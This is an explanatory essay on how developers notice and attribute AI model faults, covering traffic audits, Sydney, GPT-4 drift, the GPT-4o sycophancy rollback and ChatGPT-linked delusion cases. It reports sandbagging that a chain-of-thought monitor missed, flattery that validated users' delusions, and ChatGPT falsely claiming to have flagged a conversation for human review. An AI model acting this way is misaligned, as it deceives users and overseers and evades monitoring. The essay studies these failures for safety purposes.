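That test was retrospective and involved one fairly common behavior. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. The behavior persisted even after it was known. Its rate was 11 per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.2 and about three times that in GPT-5.4.

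The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misalignment in a sample of about 700,000 conversations, but a sample of that size can miss rare behaviors. The researchers assumed that their procedure would find anything that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds of behavior and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A behavior meets that condition if its expected count is at least about 20 in the sample, or 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. In a service with 10 million responses a day, a behavior just below that rate would still occur about 285 times daily.

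The assumption that the audit detects any behavior that appears ten times is much harder to check than the arithmetic, and it applies only to behavior that someone would call misalignment. The sample ran from March 12 to March 26, 2026, when users were already complaining about goblins, but the audit reported nothing new because a favorite metaphor isn't misaligned. The question an auditor is given limits what it can find. OpenAI notes that the same method could measure any property of a model's responses, though someone would first have to choose the property.

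Monitors that rely on the chain of thought can also miss misbehavior that the model does not write down. In April 2026 OpenAI updated the GPT-5.2 system card with results from tests of whether a monitor could infer a model's behavior from its reasoning. Detection had become worse for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. OpenAI examined the missed cases and judged them to be real failures of monitoring. In one example, a hint made the model more likely to choose a wrong answer, but the model had written that it should not use the hint, so its behavior would have looked proper to a monitor that read only the reasoning.

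Automated review may be the only way to notice a problem with an agent before damage appears. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes a system that has reviewed tens of millions of interactions by the coding agents OpenAI uses internally. It flags actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy. These criteria are broader than those of a grader for one named behavior, so the system can flag actions nobody predicted. It still needs a record of the action and enough context to work out what the user wanted. If a user asks an agent to tidy a project, the log may not show whether deleting an old folder was part of the job.

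## Early reports treated as anecdote

Attribution begins when someone at the developer decides that a report needs an explanation. Until then, nobody searches the logs or reruns the prompt. Microsoft and OpenAI set early reports aside in three well-documented cases, each time for a different reason.

### Sydney

In late 2020 Microsoft began testing a chatbot in India under the code name Sydney. Sydney ran on earlier models than the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in February 2023. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user named Deepa Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, quoting the conversation at length. The chatbot had turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen.

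*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes the Microsoft customer service representative who replied to the post. She wasn't sure she understood it and asked whether it was about Bing. Another user wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely.

The new Bing began producing similar conversations within days of its launch, and the *New York Times* put one of them on its front page. On February 19, 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The next day Ben Schmidt, of the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to Gupta's thread, then 89 days old. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases in its analysis.

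Nobody at Microsoft seems to have judged that Gupta was wrong. The person who received the complaint didn't recognize the product and may never have heard of the Indian test, which Microsoft had not publicized. The thread's title also misspelled the chatbot's name as "Sidney" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*), so a search of titles for "Sydney" would have missed it.

Parakhin's count of zero came from a search that evidently didn't cover everything. If there are ten relevant complaints and a search has a one in ten chance of finding each, it will find none of them 35% of the time. A count of zero is informative only if someone has checked how many known complaints the search would find.

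Mollman notes that *Fortune* could not confirm that the chatbot's replies in the thread were authentic, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus at first thought the exchange was a hoax. An earlier model's rudeness also doesn't prove that its successor will be rude. Even so, the thread would have justified a few long, argumentative test conversations before the launch. Microsoft's Jordi Ribas later explained that very long sessions could confuse the new chatbot and affect its tone. Matsakis excuses executives for not reading a few forum posts, but argues that they should have expected such behavior, because Microsoft had withdrawn an abusive Twitter bot in 2016 after less than a day.

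### GPT-4 in the summer of 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and some users soon complained that it had become worse at reasoning. VentureBeat found such complaints on OpenAI's developer forum and, going back several months, on Reddit. Some users had compared versions. On July 9, forum member KnowingStop (2023) claimed in *Experiencing Decreased Performance with ChatGPT-4* to have two pieces of evidence that the June version, gpt-4-0613, was significantly worse than the March version, gpt-4-0314.

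Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice president of product, replied to the wider complaints on July 13. He denied that the company had made GPT-4 dumber and suggested that people who use a model more heavily notice flaws they had missed. He also asked for examples and promised to investigate them. The Decoder's *OpenAI: "No, we haven't made GPT-4 dumber"* reports that he called one of the examples a bug.

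His hypothesis was plausible. If a model fails on one question in 100, someone who asks five questions a day sees a failure about every 20 days, and someone who asks 50 sees one about every two days. Heavier use can therefore lead to more complaints even if the model stays the same. Willison, who did not work at OpenAI, leaned the same way. In his note on *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023), he thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off, though he also criticized OpenAI for changing the model without release notes.

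The hypothesis was also easy to test, because OpenAI still offered both the March and June versions through its API. Within a week of Welinder's reply, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. They put the same questions to both versions, using a setting that removed most of the randomness from the answers. The paper's revised edition of October 2023 gives these results for GPT-4.

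| Task | Measure | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number | Correct answers | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct answers | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Writing code | Output runs as it stands and passes tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Opinion surveys | Questions answered | 97.6% | 23.4% |
| Sensitive questions | Questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answers | 86.6% | 82.1% |
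| Visual puzzles | Exact matches | 24.6% | 27.2% |
| Questions needing several lookups | Exact matches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Many readers took the study as proof that the complaints were right. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in behavior but not a loss of capability. A model acquires its capabilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. Developers then adjust its behavior by fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that they repeat regularly. After fine-tuning, a model may stop using an ability it still has.

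Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the test of prime numbers. The first edition of the paper used 500 numbers, all prime, and according to DailyAI it reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on that test, and one that always answers "composite" would score zero. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. In the code test, the June version tended to add text around its programs, which was enough to fail, and nobody had checked whether the programs themselves were correct.

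The revised edition partly addressed this objection by adding 500 randomly chosen composite numbers. The March version correctly identified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites, much better than guessing. The March version may have done better here than on Narayanan and Kapoor's set because random composites often have small factors. The June version labeled about 99% of all the numbers composite.

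Much of this difference came from Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step. The March version scored 84.0% with that instruction and 59.6% without it, while the June version scored 51% either way because it did not follow it. The June version's answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 for the March version. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change too, and accept that a change in behavior can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. Someone whose work relied on that instruction had a valid complaint in June.

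The study still can't show how many of the complaints were valid. It tested the API, but The Decoder notes that many complaints were about the difference between the API and ChatGPT, where OpenAI regularly adjusted the model. Some complaints were also older than the June version. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether GPT-4 had become better or worse.

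OpenAI made a limited concession on July 20, a week after Welinder's reply. In an updated blog post, *Function calling and other API updates*, the company wrote that most of its metrics had improved but that performance might get worse on some tasks, and that its evaluation methods weren't perfect. It didn't withdraw Welinder's claim or identify the tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI extends support for key models to 2024 after user outcry*, it also kept the March version available until at least June 2024, instead of retiring it in September 2023. The extension was probably more useful to users than the concession, because they could keep comparing versions.

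Some users claimed that OpenAI was deliberately degrading GPT-4 to save money. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence for this in the study, and Matei Zaharia, who co-wrote it, confirmed that he and his coauthors weren't suggesting it. The users were partly right about the symptom but had no support for their explanation. A developer that knows the explanation is false may also dismiss the symptom.

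### Laziness and the "winter break"

Complaints about GPT-4 rose again in late 2023, this time because it gave incomplete answers or refused to finish tasks. OpenAI (2023) responded quite differently from before. In a December 8 post from ChatGPT's account, it acknowledged the feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier", said it hadn't updated the model since November 11, and promised to look into a fix.

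A follow-up post, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, said that the model had not changed itself since that date. It added that only some prompts might be affected, and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice the pattern. In July, Welinder had suggested that users were noticing old flaws, whereas the company was now suggesting that they might be gradually noticing a recent one. In both cases complaints would grow while the model stayed constant, so they would look much the same.

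By early February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive was claiming an improvement (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). In its December posts, OpenAI had acknowledged the symptom without giving a cause.

Meanwhile, a user who replied to OpenAI's post wondered whether a model given the date might imitate people who work less in winter, an idea that became known as the winter break hypothesis. The developer Rob Lynch tested it on GPT-4 Turbo, and Willison quotes his results. Lynch gave the model the same programming task 477 times with a system prompt that set the date in May and 477 times with one that set it in December. The December answers were 4.9% shorter on average. By his calculation, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 4 million tries.

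SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that another researcher, Ian Arawjo, could not reproduce Lynch's result and considered the difference too small for users to notice. Lynch's own figures support the second point, since they imply that answers with the same date typically differed from the average length by about 15%, three times the gap between the months. A user who read a few answers could not have detected that gap, so it could hardly explain a wave of complaints. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* described the hypothesis as unproven.

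Lynch's test was better than most, with a clear comparison and a large sample. But it used only one task. A very small p-value shows only that chance is an unlikely explanation for that test's results, not that other prompts would give the same result or that the effect is large enough to matter.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, some expert testers at OpenAI felt early on that the GPT-4o update was slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its pre-release checks did not include a test for it.

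Before rolling out the update on April 24 and 25, OpenAI had to weigh these remarks against favorable results from its evaluations and A/B test. By April 27, it was clear to the company that the model was behaving badly. Besides flattering users, the model was validating their doubts and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on April 28. It later said that launching the update had been the wrong decision.

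The A/B test could not really settle the testers' doubts, because it measured success partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had used as a new training reward. OpenAI believes this reward probably made the model more agreeable, and a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well in the test. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

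The good A/B test result should have reassured people very little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering. Flattering updates do well in 80% of A/B tests because people enjoy them, and sound updates do well in 60%. After a good result, the chance that an update is too flattering rises from 10% to 13%. Suppose also that testers say an update feels off in half of the flattering cases and a fifth of the sound ones. If testers also say this update feels off, the chance rises to 27%.

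Even with a 27% chance of a problem, the update would probably be sound. But a few more days of testing would do little harm compared with releasing a flattering model to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The real probability is unknown because OpenAI's account does not include how many earlier updates drew similar remarks and turned out fine. If testers nearly always report that something feels off, their remarks are only weak evidence of a problem.

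OpenAI afterward committed to blocking launches because of qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks and planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

### Why dismissing a complaint can be reasonable

Every large service receives complaints even when nothing has changed. Suppose a service with a million daily users normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, with a standard deviation of 95. The standard deviation would be only about 32 if complaints were independent, but outages and news stories cause clusters. A new fault affects some users, and 0.5% of those affected complain. The numbers are illustrative, although the lowest and highest shares below match figures that Anthropic gave for one of its bugs in 2025.

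| Share of users affected | Affected users | Extra complaints a day | Extra complaints in standard deviations | Share of all complaints caused by the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 40 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 4% | 40,000 | 200 | 2.1 | 17% |
| 16% | 160,000 | 800 | 8.4 | 44% |

At 0.8%, daily complaints rise from 1,000 to 1,040, which is well within normal variation. A support agent who assumes that a given complaint is unrelated to a new fault will be right 25 times for every mistake. At 16%, they rise to 1,800, and anyone who looks at the daily count will see that something has happened, although the fault may be equally bad for each affected user at both rates.

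Waiting for more data helps only to a limited extent, because the usual number of daily complaints changes over time. If that number stayed constant and each day's count were independent, 40 extra complaints a day would put the running total two standard deviations above normal after 23 days. But a 4% increase in users would also add 40 complaints a day, and a busy season or a new feature could easily do the same.

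The fault that was invisible in the total becomes fairly obvious when complaints are sorted by subject. Suppose only 10 of the usual 1,000 complaints concern false claims to have checked something, and the fault adds 40 more, raising that count to 50. If the standard deviation of this count, like that of the total, is three times what it would be for independent complaints, it is about 9.5, so the rise is more than four standard deviations.

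But sorting works only if the company has a suitable category and staff apply it correctly. Gupta's complaint might have gone under Bing, abusive content, or a general category if the agent did not know what the product was. Users also describe the same fault in different words. If the 40 complaints are spread evenly over eight categories, each gets only five more than usual.

It can therefore be a mistake to dismiss all the complaints without counting them, even if it is reasonable to dismiss any one of them. Welinder partly avoided this mistake by asking for examples. But examples from people who already believe that a model has become worse don't show how often it fails. Measuring that requires running the same prompts on both versions, including prompts that nobody has complained about.

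### What first anecdotes are worth in drug safety

Drug regulators have faced the same difficulty for decades, because patients taking a medicine fall ill for many reasons. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, followed up first reports of side effects that four leading medical journals published in 1963. Of the 52 reports, 5 came from deliberate studies and 47 were essentially anecdotes, often about a single patient. Eighteen years later, Venning considered 35 of the 47 anecdotes clearly correct.

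That is a success rate of 74%, but it combines two different groups. In 28 cases the original report was already convincing, for example because the reaction came immediately, appeared at the site where the patient had received the drug, or returned when a doctor gave the drug again. The other 19 reports had no such support, and later evidence confirmed only 7 of them. Venning concluded that as many as two thirds of unsupported reports might be false alarms, and that regulators needed criteria to tell the two groups apart.

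The 74% also depends partly on his own judgment, because he counted the 28 convincing reports as correct based on the evidence in them, without requiring a later study. A doctor had also thought each report worth writing up, and an editor had thought it worth printing. Ordinary complaints to a chatbot company go through no such selection, so a much smaller share of them probably point to a new fault.

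However, an unconfirmed suspicion may still be true, because most suspicions are never properly tested. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, describe an earlier study in which Loke and others traced 63 suspected drug reactions from published case reports. Almost six years after publication, 52 of the 63 had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three.

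The 2024 study looked at suspicions that came from statistics rather than from single cases. Researchers had searched large databases for drugs with an unusually high share of reports about some reaction. Loke and colleagues found 56 new suspected reactions to 24 drugs, and no confirmation study for any of them. Other papers had cited the original reports a median of seven times. Such data call for caution partly because the databases don't record how many people took each drug. An AI company that sorts its complaints by subject has an advantage here, because it can divide each count by its traffic.

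The delay can be long even when a suspicion is correct and serious. One of the 1963 reports suggested that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks. The first verification came seven years later, and general acceptance took 13 years. Because heart attacks are common, settling the question took controlled studies of large groups rather than more anecdotes.

Ignoring anecdotes would still be a serious mistake. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, examined how doctors had discovered 18 important side effects and found that the first alert was almost always an anecdotal report. This is compatible with the low rate of confirmation, because most first reports may lead nowhere even if most important discoveries begin with one. It therefore makes sense to look for a way to check many reports with little effort.

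It often takes very little effort to check whether a language model repeats a reported behavior. Doctors can test a suspected drug reaction by giving the drug again, which they call rechallenge, but this is often unsafe. An engineer can send the same prompt to a model a thousand times without harming anyone. Checking is harder mostly when the behavior depends on a long conversation, a user's stored memory or an outside tool, because the engineer has to recreate those too.

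### What turns an anecdote into evidence

*Anecdotes as evidence* (Aronson, 2003) called for guidelines on how doctors should report suspected drug reactions. A useful report about a language model likewise needs a date, a transcript, a comparison and a count, though few users can supply all four.

A date lets the developer match a complaint to a release. If a behavior was already common before an update, the update can't have caused it. The date of Gupta's post was enough to contradict Parakhin's claim of zero negative feedback, whatever caused the behavior the post described. Complaints that a model has been worse "lately" are less useful because they don't give a date. The developer also has to record the dates of its own changes, including changes to the system prompt.

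A transcript shows what the model wrote, and sometimes this is conclusive. *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) discusses drug reactions for which a single case can be enough, although most anecdotes need formal verification. Similarly, if a model claims to have searched the web and the log contains no search, one conversation proves that the claim was false. It doesn't show how often this happens or whether it is new. The transcript should include every earlier message, the name of the model and any special settings, because the fault may depend on them. It should also include an identifier that lets the developer find the original, since people can edit pasted text. Some complaints, such as those about delusions among ChatGPT users, depend on facts about the person that no transcript contains.

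Checking a report that a model has changed usually means comparing the old and new versions on the same prompts, which is impossible if the developer has retired the old version. The prompts also need to include questions with different right answers. The first edition of Chen and colleagues' paper had dates, transcripts and 500 questions asking whether a number was prime, but all the numbers were, so the results couldn't distinguish worse arithmetic from a different habit of guessing.

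A count is necessary because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an engineer runs the accountant's spreadsheet request once on each version and both answer properly, this is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. If 12% of the new version's answers falsely claim that it checked the totals, it will still pass a single trial 88% of the time. Suppose the engineer then runs the request 100 times on each version and finds 2 false claims from the old one and 12 from the new one. If the versions were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur in only about 1 in 100 such experiments.

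## Deciding whether the cause is the model or the user

Rerunning the accountant's prompt would settle her complaint because her state of mind makes no difference to the answer. A user's state of mind may matter a great deal when people report that ChatGPT drew them or their relatives into delusions. OpenAI received many such reports in 2025, and an obvious alternative explanation was that these users were already ill or would have become ill anyway.

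Whether a model behaved wrongly is a separate question from whether it made the user ill. If a model assures someone that he lives in a computer simulation, it has behaved wrongly, even if he would have been just as ill without it. Attribution requires only finding out why the model wrote what it did. Most of the public argument has been about whether the model made people ill, which is much harder to establish.

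### What OpenAI knew and what it attributed to the model

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it, and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that the emails had alerted the company to a new behavior. OpenAI couldn't tell how common such conversations were because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

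In the same month, a woman in Utah complained to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Gizmodo published her complaint in August in *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, after requesting a year's worth of complaints about ChatGPT, 93 in all. The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo couldn't verify the story. The woman couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI, and her complaint may never have reached the company.

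OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 25 within days and restored a version from late March. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the late-March version among them. A milder form of the problem may therefore have persisted until August, when GPT-5 became the default model.

Press coverage grew from May 4, when *Rolling Stone* reported on people losing relatives to spiritual fantasies. Mind Matters describes the Reddit thread behind that article, where a teacher wrote that ChatGPT was talking to her partner as if he were the next messiah. On June 13, The New York Times (2025) reported that Eugene Torres, an accountant, had come to believe he was trapped in a simulation. OpenAI replied that it was trying to reduce ways ChatGPT might "unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing, negative behavior".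 Landymore, in *OpenAI Is Giving Exactly the Same Copy-Pasted Response Every Time*, found nearly the same words in OpenAI's replies to six articles over at least a month. The word "existing" implies that the trouble began with the user, although OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might make it worse.

On August 4, OpenAI went further in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), acknowledging rare instances in which GPT-4o fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency. On August 26, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explained that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows longer.

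| Date in 2025 | Evidence that existed by then | What OpenAI had publicly attributed to the model |
|---|---|---|
| March | Emails to Altman and others; the Utah complaint, which OpenAI may not have seen | Nothing |
| Early May | Users' complaints about flattery; the Reddit thread and *Rolling Stone* article | Flattery and reinforcement of negative emotions, in the April 25 update |
| June and July | Several detailed press reports | Possible amplification of "existing" behavior |
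| August 4 | OpenAI's own work with physicians | GPT-4o's failures to recognize delusion and dependency |
| August 26 | The Raine lawsuit | Weaker safeguards in long conversations |
| October 27 | Counts of users showing signs of crisis; clinicians' ratings of different models | Fewer bad responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o |
| November | Seven more lawsuits; the *Times* investigation, with nearly 50 cases | The same faults, but in court OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death |

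If August 4 counts as the date of attribution, OpenAI took between 126 and 156 days to get there after noticing the problem, depending on when in March the emails arrived. Staff may have reached the same conclusion earlier. In June, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, gave an internal presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users, so by then his team was treating the model as at least part of the problem.

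### Prior illness and the base rate

Some of the people in these reports had been ill for years. Police shot Alex Taylor dead in April 2025 after he came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. He had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025). In its November court filing, OpenAI claimed that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, cited in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, thinks that such trouble is rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, though it can also arise in people without them.

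Many users would become psychotic in a given year even if chatbots had no effect. Raw Story's *'You were supposed to break'* gives ChatGPT 500 million users at the time of the June reports. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year, about 125,000 of those users would have one each year, or 340 a day. That rate is a rough assumption, since rates vary considerably with age and place. Many of these people would probably talk to ChatGPT about their delusions simply because they already talked to it about everything else.

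The nearly 50 cases that the *Times* found can't show whether ChatGPT caused any illness, because the count depends as much on how cases reach journalists as on how many people fell ill. If ChatGPT caused no illness, but one in 100 of those 125,000 people had long conversations with it about their delusions and journalists heard about one in 25 of that group, the *Times* would have found 50 cases. It would also have found 50 if ChatGPT caused 10,000 extra cases and journalists heard about one in 200.

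The seven November lawsuits claim harm even to people with no history of mental illness (Fortune, 2025), but the lack of a history can't distinguish cases that ChatGPT caused from background cases. The 125,000 background cases are all first episodes of psychosis, so by definition none of those people had had an episode before.

The base rate is also a limited defense of the model. A 10% increase would mean 12,500 more people falling ill each year, and nobody could detect it from press reports. Psychosis may be the wrong comparison for some cases. Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, believed for about three weeks that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula, then recovered after consulting another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Psychotic delusions don't usually give way so easily to a second opinion. A better comparison would be how often healthy people briefly adopt a grand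 false belief, but there is no agreed rate for that.

OpenAI's own count doesn't establish whether the model or the user is the cause either. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people, whereas the assumed base rate would produce only about 3,800 first episodes a week among all 800 million. But the 560,000 include people who have been ill for years, people with mania and false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. As Platformer pointed out, the question is how far chatbots trigger or worsen these conditions, and a single count of people with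 signs of them doesn't measure that.

### What could show an effect on users

An A/B test could show whether one version of a model harms more people than another. Because the developer assigns users to versions at random, the two groups should contain nearly equal shares of people who are ill or about to become ill. Suppose each group has a million users, and 700 people using the old version show signs of psychosis or mania in a week. If 840 people using the new version do, the difference of 140 is more than three times what chance would typically produce (about 39).

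False alarms make the test much weaker. If 500 of the 700 are false alarms that do not depend on the version, a 20% rise in the other 200 adds only 40 people, about as many as chance could add. Groups of ten million would be large enough to detect such a rise. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a smaller service might not.

If the conversations from the A/B test of the April update still exist and the company's privacy rules allow it, OpenAI could run its newer distress grader on the conversations from both groups. Because the test is already finished, this would avoid deliberately giving people a model that might harm them, which would be hard to justify. The analysis would only measure signs of illness in conversations, so confirming an effect on diagnosed illness would require linked health records.

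### Drug-safety criteria applied to a transcript

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient ask when the symptoms began, whether they went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether they returned when the patient took it again, whether a larger dose made them worse, and what else could have caused them. They rely on these questions because they can't run an A/B test on one patient. Someone reading a chatbot conversation can answer some of the same questions better than a doctor could from a medical history, but can hardly answer others.

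Timing is easy to establish within one transcript because every message has a time stamp. The transcript also shows who first raised the false idea, and drug safety has no close equivalent to that. Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, it replied that it had been a year and a half, but that they felt as if they had been building worlds for much longer. It later described her past lives and twice sent her to meet a soulmate who didn't exist. Small already believed in past lives, but she had asked an ordinary question. By contrast, The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) recounts that Torres raised simulation theory himself. That makes it harder to tell whether the model introduced his delusion or developed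 one he already had.

The timing of reports across many users is less reliable evidence. The Decoder reports that the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard saw a dramatic rise in reports of chatbot-related delusions from April 2025 and regards the April 25 update as a turning point. Monthly views of his earlier article on the subject rose from about 100 to more than 1,300, and affected users and families sent him many emails. But OpenAI withdrew that update within days, and the strange emails to Altman had arrived the month before. Small and others she has met instead blame a change in April that let ChatGPT draw on all past conversations. These changes came too close together for dates alone to separate their effects. Views and emails also reflect public attention, which was growing with press coverage at the time; one man recognized his own delusion only after seeing Brooks on television.

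Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) argues that Brooks's nearly two years of using ChatGPT without trouble before May 2025 suggест a problem with the product rather than with him. The argument has some force because OpenAI had changed the product while keeping the same name. The version name in a transcript therefore helps identify which version the user had.

Having a user stop and restart using a chatbot is a poor way to test whether it caused their problem. People often stop because they have already begun to doubt the chatbot, so the doubt may explain any later improvement. It would also be wrong to restart a conversation to see whether a delusion returns. Engineers can safely test the model's side by deleting its last reply from a saved transcript and sampling new ones. They can do this for only one reply at a time, because a different reply might have changed what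 the user wrote next.

The same distinction applies to dose. Brooks spent about 300 hours in his conversation, roughly 14 hours a day for three weeks. OpenAI and MIT researchers followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But illness can also cause heavy use, since someone becoming manic may stay up all night talking. At the assumed base rate, a group of that size would have 0.02 first episodes of psychosis in a month, so the study could not have detected a change in their rate. The researchers suggested reminding people to take breaks, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside until months later. For the model, the dose is the length of the conversation, and engineers can measure its effect by asking the model the same question after 10 messages and after 1,000.

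Alternative causes are the hardest to judge from a transcript, because a lack of sleep, a new medicine or a death in the family appears there only if the user mentions it. According to the Tech Justice Law Project (2025), Jacob Irwin, another plaintiff, had a difficult breakup in December 2024 but kept sending only 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work, through March 2025. His lawyers present this as evidence that he was coping. OpenAI could equally argue that a breakup is a known strain and that people can fall ill months after one.

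The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire that doctors have used since 1981, turns such criteria into points. Unknown answers score zero. Doctors rate the drug as a definite cause if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is zero or less.

| Question | Yes | No | Use with a conversation transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | +1 | 0 | Works if they concern the same version |
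| Did the reaction follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | Works well |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | Shows when use stopped, but rarely how the person was afterward |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | Works for the model's replies, not for the person |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Works poorly |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Another version can serve as the comparison for replies |
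| Did the blood contain a toxic level? | +1 | 0 | No equivalent |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 | 0 | Can be tested for replies; ambiguous for the person |
| Did earlier exposure cause a similar reaction? | +1 | 0 | Works if older conversations survive |
| Is there objective evidence of the reaction? | +1 | 0 | Proves what both sides wrote, but is not a diagnosis |

Based on published accounts, Brooks's case gets 2 points because his delusion followed his use of ChatGPT and 1 because a transcript of more than a million words documents it. His recovery might add another point, although he doubted the formula before he stopped using ChatGPT. The total of 3 or 4 makes ChatGPT a possible cause. If a doctor could rule out every other explanation, the total would rise to 5 or 6 and ChatGPT would become a probable cause. The category therefore depends on whether there are other explanations,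 and a transcript provides less evidence about that than about the scale's other questions. The scale is untested for chatbots, and its designers chose the points with drugs in mind.

Some faults in the same transcript can be identified without a scale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied Brooks's conversation, found that ChatGPT had repeatedly claimed to have flagged it for human review at OpenAI. The company confirmed to him that ChatGPT couldn't do this. The claim was false whatever Brooks's state of mind, so the fault clearly lay with the system. One of the FTC complaints describes nearly the same behavior in early April 2025, when ChatGPT told a chronically ill user in Pennsylvania that it was contacting human support every hour. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff himself, and they sent him advice about personalization settings.

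### Comparing versions on the same conversations

If two versions of a model receive the same conversation and only one confirms the user's delusion, the user can't be the only cause. OpenAI published the largest comparison of this kind in October 2025. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations, comparing an updated GPT-5 with older models, including GPT-4o. OpenAI also ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each type, comparing the August 15 version of GPT-5 with the updated one, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates to October 3.

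| Type of conversation | Clinicians' sample | Reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o | Automated score, August GPT-5 | Automated score, October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The clinicians' ratings are the better evidence. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but if they didn't know which model wrote each answer, such disagreement tends to hide a difference between models rather than create one.

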